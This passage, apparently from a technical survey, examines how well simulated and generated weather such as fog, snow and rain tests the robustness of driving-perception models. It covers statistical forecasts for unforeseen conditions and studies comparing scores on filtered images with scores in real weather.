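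A drive in which the weather changes gradually lets the tester measure how late a monitor raises the alarm. Kaur and colleagues divided the video into clips of 16 frames and counted the clips from the first one labelled as foggy until the alarm. On average, their own monitor raised the alarm without delay, while the slowest of three others took 33 clips. These delays depend on where the tester decides that normal weather ends, because starting the "foggy" label later in the drive shortens the measured delay of every late alarm.

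### Generated weather

Generative models can change the weather in a photograph without knowing the distance to every pixel or using a three-dimensional model of the city. Mușat and colleagues trained networks to turn overcast photographs into night, wet or snowy ones. To learn to add snow, a network needs photographs of overcast streets and of snowy streets, but the two sets can show different streets. A second network removes the snow, and training penalises both networks if the result differs from the original photograph, which helps keep cars and buildings in place.

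Another network adds simulated water drops on the lens. Mușat and colleagues used these networks to make seven versions of Cityscapes, all with the original labels. The networks learned what snow and wet roads look like from Oxford RobotCar, a collection of drives recorded in Oxford, so the test shows Oxford's weather on mostly German streets.

In *ClimaOoD*, Liu and Liu (2025) gave Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, a map of where the road, cars and buildings should be, along with a description of the weather and the place. They then used a similar model to paint unknown objects, such as dogs and sofas, onto the road. This produced 10,230 images with six kinds of weather and 93 types of unknown object.

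Liu and Liu chose their 1,200 test images by hand from this training collection, so a developer training a monitor on it has to remove those images first.

Generated weather can look very realistic, but it is hard to control. A tester can ask for dense fog but cannot set the visibility to exactly 150 metres. *A-BDD* lists this as a disadvantage of such methods and prefers physical models. It also says testers need to check that objects are still in the image after the weather is changed. If the generator paints over a pedestrian, the label becomes wrong.

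### The same scene in two kinds of weather

The main advantage of adding weather to existing images is that the same scene, with the same labels, appears in two kinds of weather. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in clear photographs and 60 in foggy copies. The tester can see which pedestrians the detector missed only in the foggy copies, and might find that most of them were more than 50 metres away. Photographs taken in real fog would show different pedestrians, some of whom the detector might have missed in clear weather too.

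Reusing labels also saves a lot of work. *A-BDD* contains 35 versions of 1,820 photographs, or 63,700 images. Franchi and colleagues give 3.3 hours per image as an example of the time needed to label unusual road scenes by hand. At that rate, labelling all the images would take about 210,000 hours.

But a label is fair only if the object is visible. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object a model has to name.

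Under the fog formula, with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps only exp(−6), or 0.25%, of the original contrast. A brightness difference of 40 between coat and trousers shrinks to 0.1, which disappears when the software rounds brightness to whole numbers. The label is still "pedestrian", so the model loses points for failing to detect a person who is no longer visible.

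### The designer's choices

A simulated test contains only the weather its designer thought of. Franchi and colleagues say they know of no standard way to measure how intense bad weather is for driving, so they chose the amounts of rain, snow and fog in MUAD by eye. "Heavy" snow in MUAD may therefore be quite different from "heavy" snow in another dataset.

The designer also decides how much each condition counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, taking into account how often each occurs in the real world, but their overall score gives equal weight to all 15. Snow therefore counts as much as pixelation, which makes little sense for a car in either Norway or Dubai. Changing the weights would help with known weather, but not with the giant snowflakes in the disaster invented by Michaelis and colleagues, unless the designer had already thought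 of making flakes that large.

Another problem is that developers can download the filters and train on them, and the tests rely on developers choosing not to. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it, citing earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare models for other types. Michaelis and colleagues reserve the 15 corruptions for the final test and provide four others, such as spatter, for development.

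The benefit of such training can be narrow. Sakaridis and colleagues trained five models, each on a different density of synthetic fog. Each model did well in synthetic fog as dense as its training fog or lighter, but its score dropped in denser fog.

Training on the filter can therefore distort the ranking of models even on a fog-only test, whether or not simulated scores match real ones. A tester who knows the training densities can check for this by adding a version with denser fog than any model trained on.

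## What theory says about one shift standing in for another

Forecasting a model's performance in an unforeseen condition from its score in withheld snow or simulated fog requires an assumption that links the two. Statisticians have worked out one such assumption in detail, and it is the best defence of this practice.

### Conditions as draws from one population

An *environment* is a group of data recorded under one condition, such as one type of weather, season or region. Suppose all environments, past and future, are independent random draws from one population. Then the withheld environment and the next one the model is used in both come from that population, and the model has trained on neither, so its error on the withheld environment is a fair estimate of its error on the next.

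Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, analysed a procedure that withholds each source of data in turn, trains on the others and averages the errors. They proved that if the sources are independent draws, this average is an unbiased estimate of the error on a new source, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. The estimate is for a model trained on one source fewer than the developer has. With four weather conditions, for example, it estimates the error of a model trained on three, and the final model, trained on all four, will probably do slightly better.

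An ordinary random split lacks this property, because every source ends up in both the training and the test data. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared the two methods on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained models on four sources to recognise diagnoses, used each method to predict the AUROC on the fifth, and then measured it. (AUROC here is the chance that a model scores a random recording with a given diagnosis above one without it.)

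For one type of neural network, the random split overestimated the AUROC by 11.2 percentage points on average. Withholding whole sources underestimated it by only 0.6 points on average, but a single prediction could still be far off, because the errors had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. For the three other types of model, that standard deviation was between 2.6 and 4.5 points.

### A forecast from four conditions

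Suppose a developer withholds rain, night, fog and snow in turn, and the mean IoU falls by 5, 8, 12 and 35 points. The mean loss is 15 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the losses spread around the mean, is:

√[((5 − 15)² + (8 − 15)² + (12 − 15)² + (35 − 15)²) / 3] = √186 ≈ 13.6

The developer can now calculate a 95% *prediction interval* for a fifth condition, a range that should contain the next loss 95% of the time. If the losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the interval is:

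15 ± 3.18 × 13.6 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 15 ± 48

The factor of 3.18 is large because four values give only a rough idea of the spread, and the 1/4 allows for the uncertainty in the mean. The fifth condition could lower the model's score by 63 points or raise it by 33. That range is too wide to help a company decide whether a car may drive in unfamiliar conditions.

More conditions would narrow the interval only up to a point. With 20 conditions and the same standard deviation, it would be about ±29 points. With an unlimited number, it would still be ±27, because the conditions themselves differ.

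The calculation also makes the data look more reliable than they are. A bell curve with this mean and spread implies that the model would perform better under about one new condition in seven, which is hard to believe. The four losses aren't fully independent either, since any two of the four models share two of their three training conditions. Geras and Sutton proved that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists for their procedure.

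Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, rank the results instead of assuming they follow a bell curve. They assume only that the environments are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have turned up is equally probable. If a model trained in clear weather is tested in five other conditions, each of the five is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the fifth is worse than all of the first four is at most one in five. If the first four losses are 5, 8, 12 and 35 points, the developer can be 80% confident that the fifth will not exceed 35.

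This argument needs 19 conditions to give 95% confidence, because the chance of the next one being the worst is then one in 20. Four conditions are too few, however many images the developer collects of each. If the developer trains a different model for each withheld condition, the range must also allow for disagreements between the models. Duchi and colleagues do this by starting from the lowest and highest of the models' predictions. Other methods need even more conditions. One in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) needs at least 79 groups (here, conditions) to produce a useful 95% range for an observation from a new group.

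An average error rate can also hide environments where the model fails badly. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three-quarters of environments and 100% error in the rest. They therefore ask how many environments a developer must sample to train a model whose error stays below a chosen threshold in nearly all new environments.

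Their answer depends on how freely the available models can succeed in some environments and fail in others. Rain, night, fog and snow can be divided into successes and failures in 16 ways. Suppose that for each of the 16, the developer's type of network has some setting that does well in exactly the conditions labeled successes and badly in the rest. Good scores in rain, night and fog would then be compatible with either success or failure in snow. Dwork and colleagues call the size of the largest set of environments with this property the *domain shattering dimension*, and they show that the number of environments a developer needs grows roughly in proportion to it.

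Predicting which of two models will do better can take much less data than predicting how well either will do. Suppose model A beats model B by 4, 5, 5 and 6 points in the same four conditions. Both models may lose 35 points in snow, but the gap between them hardly changes. The gap has a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the 95% prediction interval for a fifth condition is 5 ± 2.9 points. Four conditions are enough to favour A, even though they provide very little information about how well A will do. This example assumes a steady gap. Mukhoti and colleagues found some agreement in rankings between their generated test sets and the standard ones, but a steady gap among known conditions is evidence about a fifth only if the fifth comes from the same population.

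### Why known weather is not a random sample

That premise is hard to defend for weather. Researchers choose snow and fog as test conditions because both are common and easy to label, but no one selects the truly novel conditions a model encounters in practice.

A fleet that records drives at random will still over-represent common conditions among those it observes. In 1,000 drives, a condition that affects 1% of drives is almost certain to appear, while one that affects one drive in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing. The known conditions are therefore mostly common and the unknown ones mostly rare. If rare conditions tend to be less like a model's training data, the average loss over known conditions will underestimate the loss on unknown ones. But some rare conditions, such as a double rainbow, are harmless, so the average could instead be an overestimate. Nobody can tell which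 from the scores on the withheld conditions alone.

Even without a random sample, it may be reasonable to treat known and future conditions as exchangeable if nobody has any reason to expect the next condition to be worse than the known ones. There is such a reason here, because developers have had years to adapt their cameras, labels and training methods to snow and fog, but no chance to adapt them to a condition they did not foresee.

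Another line of theory drops the random draws and assumes that each new environment is a mixture of known ones. Under this assumption, a model's error in a new environment cannot exceed its error in the worst known one. For example, if a model has an error of 10% in rain and 20% in fog, its error on a collection of 70% rainy and 30% foggy images is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13%. However, "mixture" here means that some images show rain and others show fog. The guarantee does not cover an image with rain and fog together, or one with volcanic ash. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) cites a proof that generalising beyond such mixtures is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still perform well on ash, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

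Researchers who assume a population of environments may still be pessimistic about measuring performance across it. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) calls an estimate of the risk across such a population "uninformative for a practical number of source domains".

### How often something new turns up

Although known conditions are a poor guide to how much a model will lose, they can help to estimate how often a new type of condition will occur. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is:

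(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 drives, and 12 types of condition, such as hail or wildfire smoke, each occurred in only one drive. The estimate is that 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of future drives will involve a type of condition missing from the record.

This works because a drive removed at random from the 1,000 stands in for a future one. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if it was the sole example of that type, which is true of 12 drives in 1,000. The reasoning is the same as for withholding an environment, but it treats drives as the random draws, which is much easier to justify. The recorded drives must still resemble future ones, so a thousand summer drives in California would give no useful estimate for Norway in January.

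The estimate is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of observations. With 1,000 drives, that is an error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error in this example is probably smaller, because the worst case occurs when a much larger share of the drives than here are the only ones of their type.

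Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. If no type had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though an unseen type could still appear. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the estimate's relative error cannot be reliably small without assumptions about how common the different types are.

A developer might instead ask how much driving it takes before a type of a given frequency is unlikely to remain unseen. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, studied this for traffic situations such as lane changes. A developer typically needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing every type on a list, including a hypothetical new one that makes up 0.1% of situations. If the new type makes up 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000. Hauer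 and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can always think of another type, such as one involving a kangaroo.

The 1.2% could consist of 12 unseen types that each affect 0.1% of drives, or of 12,000 types that each affect 0.0001%. In the first case, a few thousand more drives would uncover most of them. In the second, the fleet would keep meeting new types and the 1.2% would hardly fall. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that in a case like the second, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much.

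The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh use Good–Turing reasoning to estimate the share of a machine-learning model's future inputs that belong to types with too few examples. One of their datasets, of movements recorded by wearable sensors, has 14 types if they distinguish only the activity, but 78 if they add sensor tilt and movement intensity. With even finer types, about 95% of the probability fell on types with fewer than five examples. A tester who divides "snow" into wet snow, powder and snow at dusk will also find more types that occurred only once, although the weather has not changed.

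Knowing exactly how often unseen types of drive occur doesn't show how much harm they cause. Suppose that one ordinary drive in a million ends in a crash. If drives of an unseen type are equally safe, they account for 1.2% of crashes. If one in 1,000 of them ends in a crash, they account for about 92%. The Good–Turing estimate is the same in both cases. Pal and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their measure that weights each type by its consequences, but someone has to guess the weight for an unseen type. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that SOTIF, a safety standard for driving systems, classifies a situation as known or unknown and, separately, as hazardous or not.

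### A bound that compares two conditions

Theory can also compare two particular conditions without assuming a population. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the error of a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Leaving out an allowance for limited data, it is:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½·d(S, T) + λ

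S is the source, a condition with known results, and T is the target, a new condition. The theorem holds for every model in a chosen class, whatever data the model was trained on. S can therefore be snow that was withheld from training and T can be volcanic ash, so the inequality applies directly to using one shift as a stand-in for another.

The first term is the model's error in snow, which the snow test measures. Suppose it is 4%.

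The second term is half of d, the distance between the two conditions. Any two models in the class disagree with each other on some fraction of snow images and some fraction of ash images. This term is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of models. If one pair disagrees on 3% of snow images and 23% of ash images, and no pair has a larger difference, the term is 20 points.

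The last term, λ, is the lowest total a single model can reach when its error rates on the two conditions are added together. If this best joint model gets 2% of snow images and 6% of ash images wrong, λ is 8 points and the bound is 4 + 20 + 8 = 32%.

The proof takes three steps:

1. When the tested model is wrong in ash, either the best joint model is wrong too or the two disagree. The tested model's error is therefore at most 6% plus their rate of disagreement in ash.
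2. That rate is at most 20 points higher than their rate of disagreement in snow.
3. In snow, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so on at most 4 + 2 = 6% of images.

Adding these up gives 6 + 20 + 6 = 32%.

For an unforeseen condition, the tester knows only the first term. Estimating d requires images from the target, though not labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate such distances by training a classifier to tell source and target inputs apart. Calculating λ also requires labels, because it includes an error in the target. A tester with labelled images of ash could measure the model's error on them directly and would not need the bound. Using the values of d and λ from a known pair, such as snow and fog, would again assume that known conditions represent unknown ones.

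The bound can also be too loose to help, even when the tester has all the data. Snowy images are easy to tell from clear ones, so a flexible class of networks probably contains two models that agree on nearly every clear image and disagree on nearly every snowy one. Half of d is then close to 100 percentage points, so the bound allows any error rate.

The allowance for limited data makes this worse. It grows with the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and 10,000 images from each condition, the allowance is about 560 percentage points at 95% confidence.

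The bound does not predict how models will rank in ash either. Since d and λ are the same for every model in the class, the bound ranks models by their snow errors alone. Two models with snow errors of 4% and 6% would have bounds of 32% and 34% in ash, but their actual errors there could be 30% and 10%. Qualitatively, the bound implies that snow is a better stand-in for ash if models that agree in snow also agree in ash, and if one model can do well in both.

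### How repeated use wears out a withheld set

Even a well-chosen stand-in becomes less useful if developers test on it repeatedly. If they test a model on withheld snow images, adjust the model and test again, the images become a *validation set*, data used to choose between versions of a model.

Part of the damage comes from chance. Suppose 20 versions are equally good in snow, and the limited number of test images gives each score an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. With four times as many images, this falls to about 0.9 points.

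Testing on more snow images removes only part of the bias, because some adjustments really do improve the model in snow, perhaps by helping it with white roads, but do nothing for it in ash. The snow score is then accurate for snow, but the developers have selected the model to do well there, so snow is no longer exchangeable with a condition they have never worked on. This can distort the ranking of models as well as the estimate of how well each would do in a new condition, since a team that has tested 50 versions in snow has an advantage over a team that has tested two.

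One proposed remedy is to keep several withheld sets in reserve and use each rarely. But there are only four conditions, so if the developer uses rain and night for development and keeps fog and snow in reserve, only two losses remain for the forecast. With the same standard deviation of 13.6, the 95% prediction interval would extend more than 200 points either side of the mean, far beyond the range of possible scores.

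Public benchmarks are particularly hard to protect from tuning. The four withheld conditions in the Diverse Weather Dataset never change, so researchers who adopt whatever scored well in earlier papers are collectively tuning to those conditions, even if each team runs the final test only once. Simulation makes it easier to hold new conditions in reserve, since a tester can add dust or smoke to existing images, but the tester must also keep the filter that adds them from the developers.

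## Do scores on simulated weather predict scores in real weather?

Scores on simulated weather should at least predict scores in the real weather it imitates before anyone uses them to predict performance in conditions nobody has foreseen. Researchers can check this by testing the same models on simulated weather and on photographs of real fog and snow, then comparing the scores.

### Road-scene models in filtered and real weather

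Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* with models that label every pixel of a street photograph. All the models had trained on the ordinary-weather photographs in Cityscapes. The researchers measured each model's mean IoU on Cityscapes test images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C filters, then on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

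They used only the middle of the five severity levels because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Their overview lists 26 combinations of design and backbone trained on Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

Plotting each model's simulated score against its real score gives one point per model. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely these points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The first three columns of the table give the results. The last column gives the chance that the simulated test ranks two randomly chosen models in the same order as the real test, compared with 50% for guessing. This chance is calculated from the correlation r as ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that the two scores jointly follow a bell curve.

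| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | Two models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that, "for relative analysis", simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, so researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. They also write that the filters are "not universally reliable across all corruption types". The table better supports the second statement. A developer who used the fog filter to choose between two models for real fog would pick the worse one about four times in ten.

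Some of the weak results have plausible explanations. The fog filter doesn't account for distance, and the brightness filter, used as a substitute for night, makes images lighter instead of darker.

The other results are harder to explain by resemblance. Filtered snow has the highest correlation, even though Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks quite different from real snow to people. Simulated frost predicts scores in real fog better than simulated fog does. The frost filter lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph, and the researchers suggest that this may affect a model in much the same way as fog.

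Chance could also explain the frost result. If the 26 combinations supplied one point each, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost, a wide overlap. The interval for snow, 0.72 to 0.94, lies above the one for fog, so the difference between snow and fog is more credible. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because many of the models are closely related. Six, for example, are different sizes of one design, SegFormer.

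### What a correlation of 0.76 predicts

These correlations are evidence about how well simulated scores predict the order of real scores. They provide very little evidence about how well simulated scores predict the real values, because a correlation does not change if every real score falls by the same amount.

The severity setting makes the level of the scores even less informative. A filter gives higher scores at severity 2 than at severity 4, and nothing in the filter determines which severity corresponds to a foggy morning in Zurich. A tester could choose the severity that best reproduces the scores in real fog, but would need photographs of real fog to do so.

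With such photographs, a tester could also fit a line to the simulated and real scores of some models and use it to forecast another model's real score. At a correlation of 0.759, the forecast's typical error is √(1 − 0.759²), or about 65%, of the standard deviation of the real scores. If that standard deviation is 8 points, the forecast is typically off by about 5 points, compared with 8 points for guessing the average for every model.

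*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, shows a similar contrast between rank and level. It tests 61 object detectors on the flat ImageNet-C filters and on newer filters that take distance into account. Average scores on the two sets correlate strongly, so the detectors rank in much the same order on both. But the detectors failed almost completely under a few of the newer filters, including fog, and did much better under most of the others. A developer who relied on the flat fog filter could have picked a good detector and still badly overestimated how well it would work. Both sets are simulated, so this result does not show which is closer to real fog.

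Even for predicting rank, the correlation of 0.76 may overstate how well simulated scores would guide the choices developers face. The comparison includes models published eight years apart, and an old, weak model is fairly easy to tell from a new, strong one. Developers normally compare a few good candidates. If the candidates' simulated scores were spread half as widely, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would fall to about 0.50, and the chance of ranking two of them correctly would fall from 77% to 67%.

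### Better models do better everywhere

Simulated and real scores might also rise together because a model that recognises pedestrians well in clear weather will probably recognise them well in both filtered snow and real snow. The two snow scores would then correlate even if the filter had nothing in common with real snow.

The average over all 15 filters gives some reason to suspect this. It correlates at 0.759 with scores in real weather, even though only four of the filters imitate weather or daylight. The rest add noise, blur and digital faults such as pixelation, which ACDC was not designed to cover.

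A *partial correlation* measures how closely two scores agree once a third has been taken into account. Let s be the simulated score, w the score in real weather and c the score on clean images. The formula is:

r(s,w given c) = [r(s,w) − r(s,c) × r(w,c)] / √[(1 − r(s,c)²) × (1 − r(w,c)²)]

Suppose the simulated and real scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the clean score. The partial correlation is then:

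(0.76 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

Among models that are equally good on clean images, the simulated test would put two in the right order about 61% of the time.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the partial correlation depends heavily on it. With 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.63, and with 0.87 it would be practically zero. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the figures needed to calculate the actual value. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes "some correlation" between a segmentation model's clean score and its score under the worst filter in the text, but a strong one in the summary table. Clean accuracy therefore probably explains part of the 0.76, but these results don't show how much.

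In the example, the clean score predicts the real-weather score better than the simulated score does, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.76. Using both raises the correlation only to 0.82, so a developer who had already tested the models on clean images would gain almost nothing by running the weather filters.

Someone who only wants the best model for real snow can use the simulated ranking without knowing why it works. But to claim that a new training method makes models robust to snow, researchers need to show that the improvement is larger than higher clean accuracy alone would bring.

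### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already made this separation for models that name the object in a photograph. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions applied filters or other deliberate changes to images. Others, which they call *natural* shifts, used unmodified photographs gathered differently from the original test set.

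One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original. Every ordinary model did worse on it, but by a very predictable amount. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new set against accuracy on the old one, with both axes rescaled, and found that a straight line accounted for practically 100% of the variation between ordinary models. The corresponding lines accounted for 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 83% on one set of video frames. This pattern is now known as "accuracy on the line".

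The line provides a baseline for robustness. Taori and colleagues define a model's *effective robustness* as:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted set) − β(accuracy on the standard set)

β is the shifted-set accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 70% for the first and 82% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −6, even though the second is one point more accurate on the shifted set.

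They then tested whether models with high effective robustness to filters like those in ImageNet-C also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a model, it was −0.05. Some models did much better than expected on filtered images but no better than expected on new photographs.

The 0.24 does not contradict the 0.76 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. The 0.76 is a correlation between raw scores, while the 0.24 is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of standard accuracy. As the example showed, a raw correlation of 0.76 can become a partial correlation of 0.33, so both results could hold for the same models.

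But 0.24 is not an estimate of that partial correlation for road scenes, because the tasks differ and none of the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied is a weather condition. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new sample of ordinary photographs. Their result is evidence against using filters as a general measure of robustness, but it doesn't show whether a snow filter measures robustness to snow.

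The linear trend also has exceptions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A straight line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger ones. A developer who collects snow images by keeping those that the current model gets wrong could create the same kind of bend in the trend.

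Some models trained on far more data also scored above the line, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. The best of these models, trained with 300 million additional images, reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness, so extra data did not help reliably.

### Looking for filters that predict better

An average over many filters might hide a few that predict well. Taori and colleagues looked for such filters and found none that consistently predicted all their natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted the changes of dataset better than most filters did, but training on brightened or blurred images did not make models noticeably more robust to those changes. A filter that predicts well can therefore stop doing so once models are trained on it.

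*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), by contrast, reports that performance on simulated corruptions correlated with performance on real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs for the comparison, covering 100 ImageNet classes. This is a closer match than comparing filtered images with ImageNetV2, because both sets of images involve blur. The result suggests that scores on a simulated corruption may predict scores on its real counterpart, even if they are poor predictors of scores on other shifts.

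The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and DeepAugment, a training method that distorts the training images. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment, combined with another method that alters training images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Artificial changes to images can therefore produce robustness to a quite different kind of shift. This depends heavily on the method and the shift, however, since most such methods gave little or no robustness to the other natural shifts.

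In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped corruptions by how much they overlap. Roughly, two corruptions overlap when models that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. Fifteen corruptions that mostly overlap may measure only a few distinct abilities, and an average over them counts some abilities several times. Laugros and colleagues used the groups to select new sets of corruptions, which predicted robustness to natural shifts better than existing benchmarks did.

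Choosing filters this way is sensible, but the selection needs testing on natural shifts that weren't used to choose it. There are 1,365 ways to choose four filters out of 15, so with only a couple of dozen models to compare, some combinations will match the scores on a particular set of real photographs by luck. Even a selection that predicts known shifts well may not predict the next one, because known shifts are not a random sample of possible shifts, just as snow and fog are not a random sample of weather.

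*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in photographs of crowds, adjusts the simulated images instead. It sets its rain and snow filters so that two measurable properties of the filtered images, chosen separately for rain and snow, fall within the range found in real weather of that type, excluding the most extreme tenth at each end. This gives the severity levels some connection to real weather, which the levels in ImageNet-C lack.

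*CrowdCC* states that this check covers appearance and does not establish whether rankings carry over to real weather. That caution is justified, because how real an image looks is at best indirect evidence of how a model will react to it. Filtered snow looked wrong but gave the best correlation on road scenes, and the realistic images that Li and colleagues generated for training covered too little of the variety in real weather.

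### Real snowfall next to filtered rain and fog

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, used both real weather and weather simulated with image filters in one experiment, so the size of the losses from each can be compared. They cut about 35,500 images of single objects, such as cars and traffic signs, out of BDD100K photographs. They trained three types of network on about 25,000 of these images to name the object and draw a box around it.

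The real bad-weather test used 2,000 images of cars and pedestrians from drives in the Waterloo region of Canada, most of them in snowfall. The simulated test used the ordinary test images with light and heavy rain and fog filters applied. The table gives the losses for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the network judged most robust. Loss in naming is measured in percentage points of accuracy, and loss in locating is measured in points of IoU between the predicted box and the correct one.

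| Test images | Loss in naming | Loss in locating |
|---|---|---|
| Real weather, mostly snow | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Filtered light fog | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Filtered light rain | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Filtered heavy fog | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Filtered heavy rain | 21.9 | 8.9 |

The real images showed only cars and pedestrians, so the drop in classification accuracy is relative to the network's accuracy on those two classes in ordinary images.

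Real weather lowered naming scores less than any of the filters did, but it lowered locating scores more than either light filter. A tester who chose light fog because it came closest to the real loss in naming would therefore predict only about half the real loss in locating.

Diet and colleagues did not filter any images to look like snow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of real versus simulated weather from the effect of snow versus rain. The networks were also more familiar with snow than with fog before either test, because their training data contained 1,950 snow images, about 8% of the total, but only 36 fog images.

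The Canadian images also came from a different camera and country. Diet and colleagues tested the networks on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and found that the locating score fell by 2.6 points without any deliberate change in the weather. If the move to Canada lowered the score by about as much, the weather would account for only 1.7 of the 4.3 points lost, and the real conditions would look milder than light fog on both tasks.

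The ranking was more stable, with ConvNeXt-Tiny the most robust of the three networks under both real and simulated shifts. But it was also the best at locating objects in ordinary images, with an IoU of 85.8%, against 84.5% and 84.1% for the other two. Three networks are too few to tell whether it is particularly robust to weather or just better in general.

### Which weather is hardest

A developer may also use simulation to find out which weather conditions most need attention. This requires ranking the conditions for one model rather than ranking the models. A simulated test could rank one accurately and the other poorly.

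*t-RAIN* (Marathe and Prabhu, 2023) reports a case in which the order of weather conditions by score was almost reversed between simulated and real images. The paper tests a Faster R-CNN detector, trained on COCO, on finding pedestrians in two collections. DAWN contains real photographs of traffic in bad weather, while WEDGE contains images that DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, generated from descriptions of weather and traffic. The table gives the detector's average precision in per cent.

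| Weather | Real photographs (DAWN) | Generated images (WEDGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 82.7 | 22.3 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 29.7 |
| Fog | 73.3 | 62.3 |
| Dust | 59.7 | 60.9 |

Snow was the easiest condition in the real photographs and the hardest in the generated ones, and its two scores differed by 60 points. A developer who relied on WEDGE would have worked on snow first and dust almost last, although dust was the hardest condition in the real photographs. The two scores for dust differed by only 1.2 points, so a test on dust alone could have wrongly suggested that scores on generated and real images match.

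The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8. With only four conditions, chance alone would produce a correlation that low or lower one time in six. The two collections also show different streets and people, so the scores depend on more than the weather.

Marathe and Prabhu suggest a more specific cause. The people in the generated images look abnormal, which Marathe and Prabhu attribute to privacy safeguards in the image generator. A detector may miss such a person for reasons unrelated to snow. They therefore warn against using the scores to measure the accuracy of the generated images, and leave the exact cause to later work.

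A baseline score on generated images of clear weather would help separate the explanations. If the detector missed most of the people in those images too, the likely problem would be the generator rather than the snow. Filters applied to existing photographs largely avoid this problem because the people in them are real, so the reversal is a reason for caution about generated scenes more than about simulated weather as a whole.

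### From known weather to unknown weather

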